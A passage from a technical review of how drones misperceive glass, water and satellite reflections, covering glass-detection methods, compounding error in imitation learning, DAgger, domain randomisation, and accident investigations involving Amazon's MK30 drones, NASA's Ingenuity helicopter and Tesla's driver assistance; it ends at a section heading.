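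Li and colleagues use two other clues. The echo from glass peaks sharply where the beam is close to perpendicular, and a direction in which the strongest and last echoes differ probably contains a reflective surface. Their program fits a plane to such points in each scan and merges the planes from all the scans into one map. Once the map is complete, it removes points that lie behind a known pane. On three indoor recordings, this removed 88% to 97% of the reflected points, compared with 66% to 80% for their earlier method, which treated each scan separately.

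Only 54% to 57% of the points that the program identified as glass or mirror were labelled correctly. Most of the errors came from walls flush with a window, which the program could not separate from the pane. These errors hardly matter for avoiding collisions, since a wall is an obstacle too. A more serious limitation is that the program finishes its map after the robot has travelled the route, so it can clean up the map for a second visit but cannot warn a drone on its first approach. The program also used the phantoms to recover part of a wall outside the robot's direct view, by mirroring them back across the pane.

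### Finding the speckle from a perpendicular ray

*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a glass detector that runs during flight on a 280-gram quadrotor. When a time-of-flight camera roughly faces a pane, the ray that meets the glass at a right angle returns to the camera and appears as a small bright speckle. The pixels around it are empty because their light did not return. The detector gets the true distance of the glass from the speckle, and the pane's orientation from the speckle's position in the image.

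The quadrotor also carries a sonar, which supplies a single distance straight ahead. The program discards depth readings more than a small margin beyond that distance, which removes most of what is visible through the pane. Two image filters, one shaped like a disc and the other like a ring, then search for candidate speckles. Each candidate has to be fairly round, with

4π × area / perimeter²

above about 0.5 (a perfect circle scores 1). It must also have mostly empty space around it and appear in up to three images. The program then fills the empty region around the speckle with the speckle's depth, adding a slight gradient to represent the pane's tilt. The navigation software receives a depth image in which the window is solid.

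Precision is the share of detections that were glass, and recall is the share of glass that the program detected. For the first four tests below, a person carried the quadrotor towards a single pane.

| Test by Hopkins and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, clear glass | 92.3% | 96% |
| 5 degrees off, clear glass | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Head-on, objects behind | 92.1% | 79.6% |
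| 5 degrees off, objects behind | 100% | 41.3% |
| Autonomous flight in a mock glass room | 92.9% | 72.3% |
| Real room, half glass | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Real glass hallway | 82.6% | 62% |
| Real floor with a glass-walled centre | 91.2% | 50.4% |

Recall is the most relevant measure for collisions, and it fell to 41.3% at an angle of only 5 degrees with clutter behind the glass. The sonar helped head-on, where switching off its filter reduced recall from 79.6% to 65.7% with objects behind the glass. At 5 degrees, switching off the filter made no difference to recall. The team explains that the speckle at that angle did not always fall in front of an object, so the filter had less to remove.

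Several causes of missed glass persist as the drone approaches a window, so seeing the window many times makes up for a 50% recall less than it would if the misses were random. Stickers on some panes prevented a speckle from forming. On the glass-walled floor, seven panes had objects within 10 centimetres behind them, too close for the sonar filter to separate from the glass. Detection is also unlikely when the drone flies along a façade with its camera pointing ahead, because no ray in the camera's view then meets the glass at a right angle.

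The program ran at 2 hertz to leave computing power for other tasks. If it requires three detections before it accepts a pane, a drone moving at 1 metre per second travels at least a metre between the first detection and the third. The team compared the program with two image-based networks, both too computationally demanding for the quadrotor's processor. One of them, GDNet, had higher recall on clear glass at 5 degrees (97.2%) but produced many more false alarms.

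### Confirming glass by touch

False alarms are also a problem, because a drone that treats every doorway as a possible window may find no way through a building. Chen and colleagues have the drone check for glass by touch. A network first marks possible glass in the colour image. The program then takes depth readings around the edge of each marked region, where the frame is usually opaque, and fits a plane through them. If the planned route crosses that plane, the drone stops 1 metre in front of it and moves forward at 0.2 metres per second, using two flexible feelers that weigh 3.3 grams each. If a feeler bends, the program adds the pane to the map at the point of contact. If the drone gets 1 metre past the expected position without touching anything, the program dismisses the pane. At that speed, a false alarm delays the drone by about 10 seconds.

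In simulation, this drone completed ten navigation tasks in an average of 223 seconds and touched glass about five times. A planner that avoided every suspected pane took 282 seconds and flew nearly twice as far. Another planner, which detected glass only by bumping into it, took 265 seconds and made about 36 contacts.

The real-world trials covered three scenes. In the first, the drone touched a glass door and then flew over it. In the second, two fixed windows blocked the only ways to its goal, and the drone safely ended the attempt. In the third, one half of a sliding window was open, but the image network marked both halves as glass. The drone touched the glazed half, made no contact in the open half and flew through. Chen and colleagues describe one flight per scene and give no success rate.

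Touch can correct only false detections, where the network marks a pane that isn't there. If the network misses a real pane, the drone never slows down to check for it and may crash into it.

### Reconstructing panes from images and depth

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, start from a network, Depth Anything 3, that has learned from a very large number of images what shape a scene is likely to have. Its output is a depth prior, which gives relative depths without a reliable scale. The depth camera supplies the scale but is often wrong on glass. The method looks for two numbers, a scale s and a shift t, that bring the two into agreement:

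D_aligned = s × D_prior + t

The program calculates s and t from a few pixels in one small patch of the image, because bad readings would distort a fit to all the pixels at once. It then adds up the resulting error over the whole image. It repeats this for many patches and keeps the pair with the smallest total error. As long as most of the image is not glass, that pair should come from a patch with reliable readings.

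The team tested this on 917 indoor images, working out the true depth of each pane from hand-marked points on its frame. On the 316 images where glass had corrupted the camera's depth most, the average relative error fell from 0.323 with the ordinary fit to 0.172, which is still about half a metre at a distance of 3 metres. The team selected the other 601 images because the raw camera depth was already within 0.03 of the truth, and the new method's error on these was 0.055. Using the correction everywhere would make the depth slightly worse in most of these images, so a robot would need a way to detect when to use it.

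Two kinds of failure remained. Sometimes the network itself gave the depth of the objects behind the glass. In other images, a large pane caused the sensor to return plausible but wrong distances over most of the view, and these outweighed the good readings. The team also used a phone to record a lobby and planned routes through the resulting maps, though no robot followed them. The route planned from raw depth went through the glass doors, while the one planned from corrected depth went around them.

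Guo and colleagues rely even less on the image for distance. A network outlines the glass in the image, and the program estimates the pane's position from lidar points on the surrounding frame. If one of those points belongs to something behind the window, the program can place the pane at a slant across open floor. On a 6-metre pane, an error of 10 degrees moves the far end by about 1 metre.

To catch such errors, the program checks the angle with geometry that needs no depth. The top edge of a window makes a line in the image, and that line together with the camera's centre defines a plane in space. If n is the perpendicular to this plane and g the direction of gravity, a level window edge must run in the direction

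n × g

The program rejects a lidar pane that deviates too far from the direction of the cross product, which is perpendicular to the two vectors that produce it. The limit is stricter for longer panes. The program keeps checking accepted panes as the robot moves and removes any that cross walkable floor or no longer line up with glass in the image.

The team drove a wheeled robot for 2.1 kilometres through nine scenes and ran each method on the recordings, with space divided into 1-metre cubes. With the same narrow camera view, GlassGuard marked 82% of the glass at some point, compared with 61% for a learned method called MonoGlass3D and 44% for Zheng and colleagues' method. A panoramic camera raised GlassGuard's figure to 85%. GlassGuard's map also had about 17 cubes wrongly marked as occupied at a time, compared with 290 for MonoGlass3D and 85 for Zheng and colleagues' method.

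The comparison has to include false cubes, because a map that marked everything as solid would cover all the glass. MonoGlass3D covered more of the glass within 2 metres of the robot than GlassGuard did with the same camera, 98% against 84%, but it produced so much clutter that planned paths sometimes shrank or disappeared. The scoring was generous for a small drone, since a neighbouring cube counted as a hit. With half-metre cubes, the panoramic version's coverage within 2 metres fell from 89% to 81%.

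GlassGuard assumes that panes are flat and nearly vertical, and it took about 0.7 seconds per image on a laptop graphics card that a small quadrotor could not carry. Its planning examples show routes that avoid glass, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how often a robot reached its goal. No collision rate over repeated flights has been published for the three image-based systems or the speckle detector. The closest result here is the *Saranga* drone's 17 successes in 22 flights, which were flown among sheets of plastic film rather than glass.

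### Water, and satellite signals near façades

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33 and reflects only 2% of light head-on, rising to about 13% at an incidence angle of 70 degrees. A still pool therefore causes the same two errors as a window. The sensor detects either the bottom of the pool or a reflection of the sky instead of the water's surface. *Saranga* names water, glass and acrylic as materials on which lidar and other depth sensors perform poorly.

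Water can also disturb a drone that never comes close to touching it. Many drones hold their position with a downward camera, which multiplies the apparent motion of the ground by the drone's height to get its speed. Suppose a drone flies at a height h above a still pool, under branches at a height H above the water. Their reflection appears H below the surface, so its distance from the camera is h + H, and the calculated speed is

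v_measured = v × h / (h + H)

With h at 2 metres and H at 8 metres, the drone measures one-fifth of its true speed. A reflected cloud is so far away that it barely moves in the image, so the drone can drift while its camera indicates that it is hovering. Ripples cause a different error because their movement looks like the drone's. An ultrasonic altimeter would still measure the height correctly because sound reflects well from water, but it doesn't measure sideways speed.

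Satellite positioning offers a way round the camera outdoors, though a façade can mislead it in much the same way as a mirror misleads a lidar. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite from the signal's travel time, again assuming a straight path. If the signal bounces off a wall directly opposite the satellite, the extra distance is

2 × d × cos E

where d is the receiver's distance from the wall and E the satellite's angle above the horizon. For a wall 10 metres away and a satellite 30 degrees up, the signal travels about 17 metres too far. Windows with a thin metal coating, common in modern offices, reflect these radio signals well.

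The resulting position error is usually smaller than 17 metres, because the receiver combines signals from several satellites and may also pick up the direct signal. When the direct and reflected signals overlap, they shift the measured distance by only part of the difference between their paths. The error can be larger in a courtyard, where the walls can block the direct signal from a low satellite. The receiver then picks up only the reflection, and the measured distance includes the full extra path. An error of a few metres is enough to put the drone's estimated position on the wrong side of the glass.

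## How a wrong sensor reading becomes a crash

A position estimate on the wrong side of a window can cause a crash only if the drone acts on it, and a better reading often arrives first. Whether the drone crashes depends on how long the error lasts, how far the drone travels in that time, and whether its movement makes the next reading worse.

### How long a drone can miss a wall

Suppose the courtyard drone normally detects a wall from a distance R of 5 metres, flies at a speed v of 3 metres per second and brakes at a rate a of 3 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 1.5 metres, to stop. Leaving computing delays aside, it can miss the wall for

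t = (R − v²/2a) / v = (5 − 1.5) / 3 ≈ 1.2 seconds

before a collision becomes unavoidable. That is about 35 images at 30 hertz. If each image had an independent 50% chance of missing the wall, all 35 would miss it about once in 34 billion approaches.

Misses on glass are not independent, because the conditions that hide a pane in the first image usually hide it in the next 34. A one-second loss of usable images, like the one in the tunnel experiment, would also use up most of the margin. At 6 metres per second, the drone needs 6 metres to stop but detects the wall from only 5, so it has no margin.

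### How feedback turns an error into movement

A drone also uses its sensors to control its own speed. To hover, the controller tilts the drone until the estimated speed is zero. If the estimate is the true speed v plus an error b, the controller settles where

v + b = 0, so v = −b

If a hovering drone's speed estimate is wrong by half a metre per second, the controller holds the estimate at zero while the drone drifts at half a metre per second. The controller is working correctly, and a better one would only hold the wrong speed more precisely.

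The downward camera on the drone above the still pool measured one-fifth of the drone's true speed. If the planner commands 1 metre per second, the controller accelerates until the measured speed reaches 1, at which point the drone is flying at 5. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the drone needs 25 times the distance that the planner allowed.

In both examples the drone flies at the wrong speed, which doesn't make its sensors work any worse, but other reactions degrade the next reading. A drone that turns sharply to avoid a phantom obstacle blurs its images and loses the features it was tracking. Its position estimate is then less accurate when it has to avoid the real wall.

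### Compounding error in a policy that copies an expert

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound of T²ε describes the same feedback in imitation learning, where a network (the learner) copies an expert's recorded actions. As before, ε is the chance of a wrong action at each step along the expert's path, T is the number of steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1.

In the worst case, the learner has no idea what to do once it leaves the expert's path, and every remaining step costs 1. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. Adding this up over a flight of T steps gives

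extra cost ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

T is squared because a longer flight has more opportunities for a first mistake and more steps left for that mistake to affect. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be Tε, or 0.1. The bound is somewhat loose, since the expected total is about 4.9 if mistakes occur independently and none is corrected.

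At ten decisions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds. A one-minute flight has 600 steps, so T²ε is 360 out of a possible 600. Engineers who tested the learner on more recordings of the expert would still measure 99.9% accuracy, because those recordings contain none of the situations that follow a mistake.

The worst case does not occur if the learner can recover. If it gets back to the expert's path within five steps of each mistake, the extra cost in the 100-step flight is about 0.5. Recovery is easier in open air, where a drone can be a metre off course without hitting anything, than in a doorway. It also helps if the expert's recordings include some recoveries, for example after wind pushed the drone off course. A well-made flight controller can correct many small mistakes before they affect the policy's input by keeping the drone level and steady.

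### Training on the learner's own states

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's flights as before. Then it flies, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it got into. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. In the early rounds the expert may take the controls part of the time, so the learner doesn't crash before it has collected anything useful. After several rounds, the data include the off-course positions that the learner's mistakes produce and how to recover from them.

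If ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations that it gets into itself, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could repair any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.5. When a single wrong action can destroy the drone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at T²ε. DAgger can teach a learner to correct its mistakes only where there is still time to correct them.

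DAgger suits simulators because crashes there do no damage and the expert can be a slow planning program with access to the true map. The courtyard drone shows two limits. If the simulated depth sensor always detects glass, the learner's mistakes will never produce a reading that passes through a pane, however many rounds it flies. A simulator with realistic glass would produce such readings, but the expert would then give conflicting answers. If 100 identical readings of open space come from 80 real openings and 20 panes, the expert will use its map to answer "continue" 80 times and "brake" 20 times, and no network can match both answers from the same input.

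Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, already trains on the states the policy reaches. But when this training happens in simulation, the policy can become expert at recovering from simulated mistakes without practicing recovery from those a real sensor causes.

### How faults spread in a modular chain and in a single network

In a modular drone, a missed window pane affects each stage in turn. Once the map shows the window as free space, the planner finds a short path through it, and the controller follows that path to within a few centimetres. Every stage after the first works correctly given its input. The depth image usually contains a distance for each pixel but no measure of uncertainty, so the planner can't distinguish the window from an open door.

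A map can also preserve an error after its cause has gone. Mapping programs typically store the odds that each small cell of space is occupied. Suppose a program starts with even odds for a cell, divides them by 1.5 whenever a ray passes through it, and multiplies them by 2.3 whenever a ray stops there. After ten rays have passed through the glass, the odds are about 1 to 58, and it takes five correct detections in a row to bring them back above even. The calculation counts the ten rays as independent evidence, although they all repeat the same mistake. Many programs limit how high or low the odds can go so that the map can change more quickly.

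The same memory protects the drone from brief errors, since one false reading hardly changes the odds in a cell the drone has observed many times. Similarly, the position-tracking program predicts each measurement from the drone's recent motion and can discard one that differs too much from the prediction. This check catches sudden errors but misses slow drift, because each new measurement is close to the last.

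An end-to-end network has no separate map or position estimate in which errors can build up in this way. If it also has no memory, a washed-out image affects only the command computed from that image. The next clear image produces a sensible command again, although the drone has moved by then. The network may also use evidence that a modular chain discards, such as a window frame that is visible in the image but lost when a depth program reduces the image to distances. But an unfamiliar pattern of glare can change the motor command directly, with no intermediate check on whether the implied distance or speed is possible. Networks with memory can carry an error forward much as a map does, but they store it in numbers that engineers cannot easily interpret.

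After an accident, an investigator can use a modular drone's log to find when its altitude estimate became wrong, but for an end-to-end drone the investigator has only images and commands to work from.

### Two Amazon drones at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, without injuring anyone. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet.

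The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, attributed the loss of power in flight to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" (record WPR25LA063, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*).

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg, drawing on NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain, that faulty lidar readings indicated they had landed, and that the update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, however, the NTSB's final report states that there was no rain in the area that day. The record's entry for visual flying conditions does not rule out light rain, because that category depends on visibility and distance from cloud.

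Both accounts blame the update and the false altitude, so this was a software fault. If Bloomberg is right about the rain, a form of distribution shift also contributed, but it was unusual because the software had changed and the weather had not. Rain is common in Oregon in December, and the updated software could not cope with conditions that the earlier version had handled better. Light plays no role in either account.

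The software had to decide whether the drone was on the ground, and "yes" switched off the propellers. A single wrong decision could therefore cause a crash, and compounding error had little to do with it. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 66 metres would reach the ground in less than four seconds, which leaves little time to reverse the decision. In DAgger's bound, u, the term for how much harm a single mistake can do, was about as large as it can be.

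Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also detected the ground with two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that pushed in when it landed. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Suppose each sensor gives a false landing signal on 1 flight in 10,000, independently of the others. Two of the three would then agree falsely on about 3 flights in 100 million. Independence is a fair assumption here because rain or a lidar software error cannot push in a metal prong, but it would not be for three lidars running the same software.

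Three people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

The failure of two drones within four minutes suggests a shared cause. If the fault struck 1 in 5,000 flights independently, the chance of it striking both flights in a given pair would be 1 in 25 million. Drones in one fleet run the same software and often fly in the same weather, so whatever brings down one can also bring down another.

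### Dust in Arizona

Amazon found another altitude problem in commercial service near Phoenix, but it did not cause an accident. Amazon wrote on its website that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong reading of its height above the ground. The company paused deliveries in January 2025 and told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration approved a test plan on 12 March that covered changes to the altitude-sensing software. Deliveries resumed in April.

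This is a clearer case of distribution shift than Pendleton, because the air in Phoenix was dustier than at Amazon's other sites. Amazon wrote that it had expected the extra dust and designed the drone to be safe in it, but learned how the dust affected the sensor only from flights there.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity was a small NASA helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021. It tracked its motion by following pebbles and other surface features with a downward-facing camera. Its engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had designed the system for flat ground with plenty of texture, and for at most five flights. By January 2024, it had flown 71 times and reached a region of steep, almost featureless sand ripples.

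JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reconstructs Ingenuity's 72nd flight, a short vertical hop on 18 January. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and contact was lost.

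A controller can correct only the sideways speed in its estimate, and without visual features that estimate depends on inertial sensors. An accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure, not Ingenuity's) would add 1.2 metres per second of undetected speed over 12 seconds. Photographs taken afterwards indicate that Ingenuity touched down with high horizontal speed, which is consistent with this kind of error. It most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that the load snapped all four rotor blades. The damaged rotor then shook off the rest of one blade and drew so much power that communications failed.

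Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data and that the lack of surface texture was the most likely explanation. According to SpaceNews, he added at a scientific meeting in December 2024 that steep local slopes may have contributed. The probable cause is therefore distribution shift, since the ground differed from what the engineers had designed for. This explanation does not depend on unusual lighting, because the sand would have offered few features in any light.

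Ingenuity had flown safely over similar ground four weeks earlier, on Flight 70. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes that terrain as the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand the helicopter had ever crossed. One safe crossing was weak evidence that a later flight would be safe, especially because a small speed error matters much more at touchdown than 12 metres up.

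### Tesla's driver assistance in glare and dust

The best-documented inquiry into cameras and difficult light concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system for cars that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

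NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the results of the preliminary stage of the agency's investigation, which ended on 18 March 2026. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency found further crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency names glare and airborne dust or similar obscurants as conditions of concern, but it does not say how many of the nine crashes involved each.

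The driver was the last safeguard in these crashes, but a driver has little reason to take over without a warning and no time to do so if the warning comes just before impact. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects it has undercounted the crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

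NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA's latest official step is a 2 July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which required an answer by 12 August. No outcome appears to be public as of early October 2026.

The agency has therefore not yet established a defect, and distribution shift is only a possible explanation. Low sun is common on roads, and Tesla may have trained its detection software on thousands of examples of it but set the warning threshold too high. In its letter, the agency asks for the information that would distinguish between these explanations, including the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, the counts of missed detections and false alarms, and any threshold changes. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility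 alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

### Crashes without an established cause

Some other crashes may have happened this way, but their causes have not been established. In October 2024, a DJI M300 drone was surveying the Thames in London from about 1 metre above the water. When the pilot paused it to avoid a pier, it lost height and fell in. The official record gives no cause. CHIRP's *Vision Systems*, from a British programme for confidential safety reports, suggests that the drone's downward infrared sensor disagreed with its air-pressure altimeter. The M300's manual warns that its downward vision may fail over water, and its infrared sensor needs a surface that reflects more than 10% of the light, several times what still water reflects from directly above. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

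Two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. FLYING reports that the first drone's last broadcast altitude was about 200 feet, the height planned for the flight, and that the crane's boom could reach about 300 feet. The second drone descended from 200 to 60 feet before contact with it was lost, possibly after the impact. These facts fit either a failure to detect the boom or a route planned from a map that did not include it. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) lists the inquiry as a factual report, which sets out the evidence before a finding of cause. In November another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* describes a later collision with an apartment building in Richardson. Thin cables and buildings with windows are hard for some sensors to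 detect, but without a record of the sensor readings, neither crash is evidence about light or glass.

### Whether simulated tests came before the accidents

No public record shows that any of these systems passed a simulated test before it failed in the real world. Press accounts of the Pendleton update describe no simulation. The crashes happened during test flights of the new software at a closed range, where a fault does less harm than it would over a customer's garden.

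Amazon's post describes physical testing that totaled 5,166 flights and 1,300 flight hours by early 2025. To simulate obstacles, staff put up a real crane and flew a real helicopter in the drone's path. They also shut down motors in flight and disabled the main flight computer. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a similar test that February, in which staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 to see how it would land. That flight ended in a collision. The only computer model in Amazon's post is of the delivery area, and the company uses it to plan routes around known buildings and power lines.

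JPL's account of Ingenuity states the assumption of flat, textured ground but describes no simulated landings on sand ripples. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any simulations related to the alleged defect, and the results are not public. These accidents are therefore evidence of how wrong readings cause damage, and in Ingenuity's case probably of distribution shift, but they cannot show how often a system with such a fault still scores well in simulation. To learn that, an investigator would need both the simulated runs and the flight log, and could then look for the first moment when their altitude or speed estimates diverged.

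## How domain randomisation works and where it stops

Domain randomisation trains a drone in many simulated worlds rather than one, because engineers can't list in advance every kind of light, gust or wall it will meet. Before each training flight, a program picks random values for simulator settings such as the strength of the sun or the mass of the drone. A policy that copes with thousands of different simulated worlds may also cope with the real one, even if none of them matches it closely.

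### The algorithm and its settings

Let ξ stand for one complete list of settings and ν for the probability distribution from which the program draws it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw ξ from ν.
2. Fly the current policy in the simulator with these settings.
3. Adjust the policy to increase its return.

The goal is the policy with the highest average return over all the draws,

π_DR = arg max_π E_{ξ∼ν}[ J_ξ(π) ]

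where J_ξ(π) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ. Engineers who train by imitation can use the same random worlds and change only step 3, which then moves the policy's actions closer to the expert's.

Aljalbout and colleagues list texture, lighting, sensor noise, mass, inertia and system delays among the usual settings. For the courtyard drone, the settings that concern light might look like this (the ranges are invented):

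| Setting | Range | Real conditions it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's height | 0 to 70 degrees | Sunrise to midday |
| Sun's direction | 0 to 360 degrees | Any orientation of the building |
| Strength of light | 10 to 100,000 lux | Dim stairwell to direct sun |
| Number of lamps | 0 to 6 | Unlit yard to floodlit yard |
| Lamp position | 2 to 10 metres above ground | Wall lights and masts |
| Colour temperature | 2,500 to 8,000 kelvin | Warm bulbs to blue shade |
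| Exposure error | Up to 8 times too dark or too bright | Automatic exposure that lags |
| Wall texture | 1,000 images | Brick, plaster, cladding, posters |

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. If the program draws the strength of light evenly between 10 and 100,000 lux, 99% of the training flights will be brighter than 1,000 lux, and the drone will rarely practise in dim light. If it instead gives each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 lux, the same probability, half of the flights will be below 1,000 lux.

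Automatic exposure takes several images to adjust to a change in light, so a program that draws a new exposure error for every image trains the drone on flicker and never on a one-second whiteout. The program also has to apply the error before it cuts off the brightest values, or the "overexposed" images will still contain detail that a real camera would have lost.

### From hallways to racing gates

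One of the earliest uses of the method was on a drone. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, built twelve simulated hallways, kept three for evaluation, and filled the other nine with random textures, furniture and lights. The images were far from photorealistic. Their network took a single colour image and scored each flight direction in a 41 by 41 grid by how well the drone would avoid obstacles flying that way.

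They then flew a small commercial quadrotor through two university buildings, although the network had never trained on a real image. In the first building, the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, one every 27 metres. The second had narrower halls, glossy, textureless walls and stronger air currents, and the drone collided four times in 55 metres. A simpler network, which predicted only whether an obstacle was within 1 metre, collided about twice as often per metre. But that network had also trained in the randomised hallways, so the comparison does not measure what randomisation contributed.

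In a separate test, Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to mark free space in an image and compared them on 620 real images. The network trained with random textures and lights did better than two trained with fixed ones, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of one of the buildings in the test. Varied training images helped more than realistic ones in this test, but the networks only labelled images and did not fly a drone.

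In 2017 Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to object localisation, training a network to locate objects in camera images so that a robot arm could pick them up. *Deep Drone Racing* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) later applied it to fast drone flight. The network chose a direction and a speed from each image, and a conventional planner and controller flew the drone. The network was trained with a version of DAgger in which the expert took over whenever the drone strayed more than a set distance from the ideal path. This distance started at half a metre and increased as the network improved.

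The team randomly chose from 30 textures for the background and floor and 10 for the gates, and varied the gates' shape. They varied the lighting by changing how the surfaces responded to ambient light (from 0 to 1) and how much light they emitted (from 0 to 0.3), without moving any lamps. They drew both values separately for the background, the floor and the gates. This changes how bright the surfaces look relative to each other, but it produces no new shadows or glare.

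Even so, the network transferred to a real 21-metre track with four gates. The team compared it with a network trained on real images of the same track, taken with either four or two lamps on. The two networks did about equally well in that lighting, but with only one lamp on, the simulator-trained network did better, by up to 36%. Each result is an average of ten runs at about 2 metres per second.

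Loquercio and colleagues also tested which randomised settings mattered most for transfer, using about 10,000 real images from indoor sites. Random illumination reduced the network's error the most, and random gate shape reduced it the least. They left the background out of this comparison because its importance was already well known. In simulation, a network trained without random backgrounds could not get through a single gate when the background was new. According to the team, the ranking arose because the simulated gates already resembled the real ones, while the simulated lighting did not. If so, the ranking depends as much on their simulator as on the effect of lighting, and a better renderer could change it.

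### What recent drone policies vary

Appearance still matters for drones that fly on colour images. Huang and colleagues randomised scene appearance for such a drone, but they also aligned the network's features for simulated and real images, so their results do not isolate the effect of randomisation.

Other teams remove appearance from the image before it reaches the policy and randomise mostly geometry and physics. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, trained a drone on depth images of narrow openings. They moved the corners of each opening at random and tilted it by up to 80 degrees either way. They varied the physics much less, measuring the drone's drag and response times in real flights and then changing each by at most 10%.

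In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the camera image to a black-and-white mask of the opening's frame. Their drone, 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, had to pass through a tilted slot of 60 by 20 centimetres, which left 5 centimetres above and below. It succeeded in 29 of 30 flights at tilts of up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper ones. The team had lit the frame so that it was easy to pick out by colour. With an unlit frame and a learned network to find it, the drone still succeeded in most trials from 2 to 4 metres away, but failed more often from further off, where the mask was worse. Using a mask therefore shifted part of the problem of handling changes in appearance from the policy to the network that produces the mask.

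Wu and colleagues also removed random settings from training one at a time and flew each resulting policy on a real drone. The drone received computer-generated images, so only the physics could differ from training. At tilts of 60 and 80 degrees, success fell markedly when training left out either random pushes on the drone or random variation in its response to commands. Varying the delay of the low-level controller made no significant difference when the other two were present. The team attributes this to the drone's short delay of about 20 milliseconds, which lets the policy correct itself quickly.

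### Why training in wrong worlds can work

The simplest explanation for why domain randomisation works is that reality falls inside the training range. If the real sun, walls and motors all have values that the program could have drawn, the real world is one more draw. The policy has probably never trained on that exact combination, but it has trained on similar ones.

Randomisation can also teach a policy what to ignore. If the colour of the walls changes from flight to flight but the right action stays the same, training favours features that still help predict that action, such as the outline of a doorway. This can also make the policy ignore useful cues. Loquercio and colleagues point out that a network trained on one real track can use landmarks in the background to find its way when no gate is in view. Their network trained with randomisation could not, and fell back on habits such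 as always turning right. They expect it would fail on a figure-of-eight track.

Other settings do affect the right action. A heavier drone needs more thrust, so a policy that ignored mass would fly badly. But a policy with a memory can estimate the mass from how the drone responded to the last few commands. This works because the program picks the mass at random once per flight and keeps it fixed. Wu and colleagues' ablation shows how much such a policy depends on the quality of its training. They trained a teacher policy that received the drone's true position and speed, then trained a student to imitate it from a history of images. Removing one random setting hardly affected the teacher, but the student, which had to infer its speed from the images, got much worse.

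Memory could also help with lighting. A policy that compares successive images could learn to recognise a flare ghost by its fixed position, if it trained in a simulator that renders flare.

### How much a randomised policy can lose

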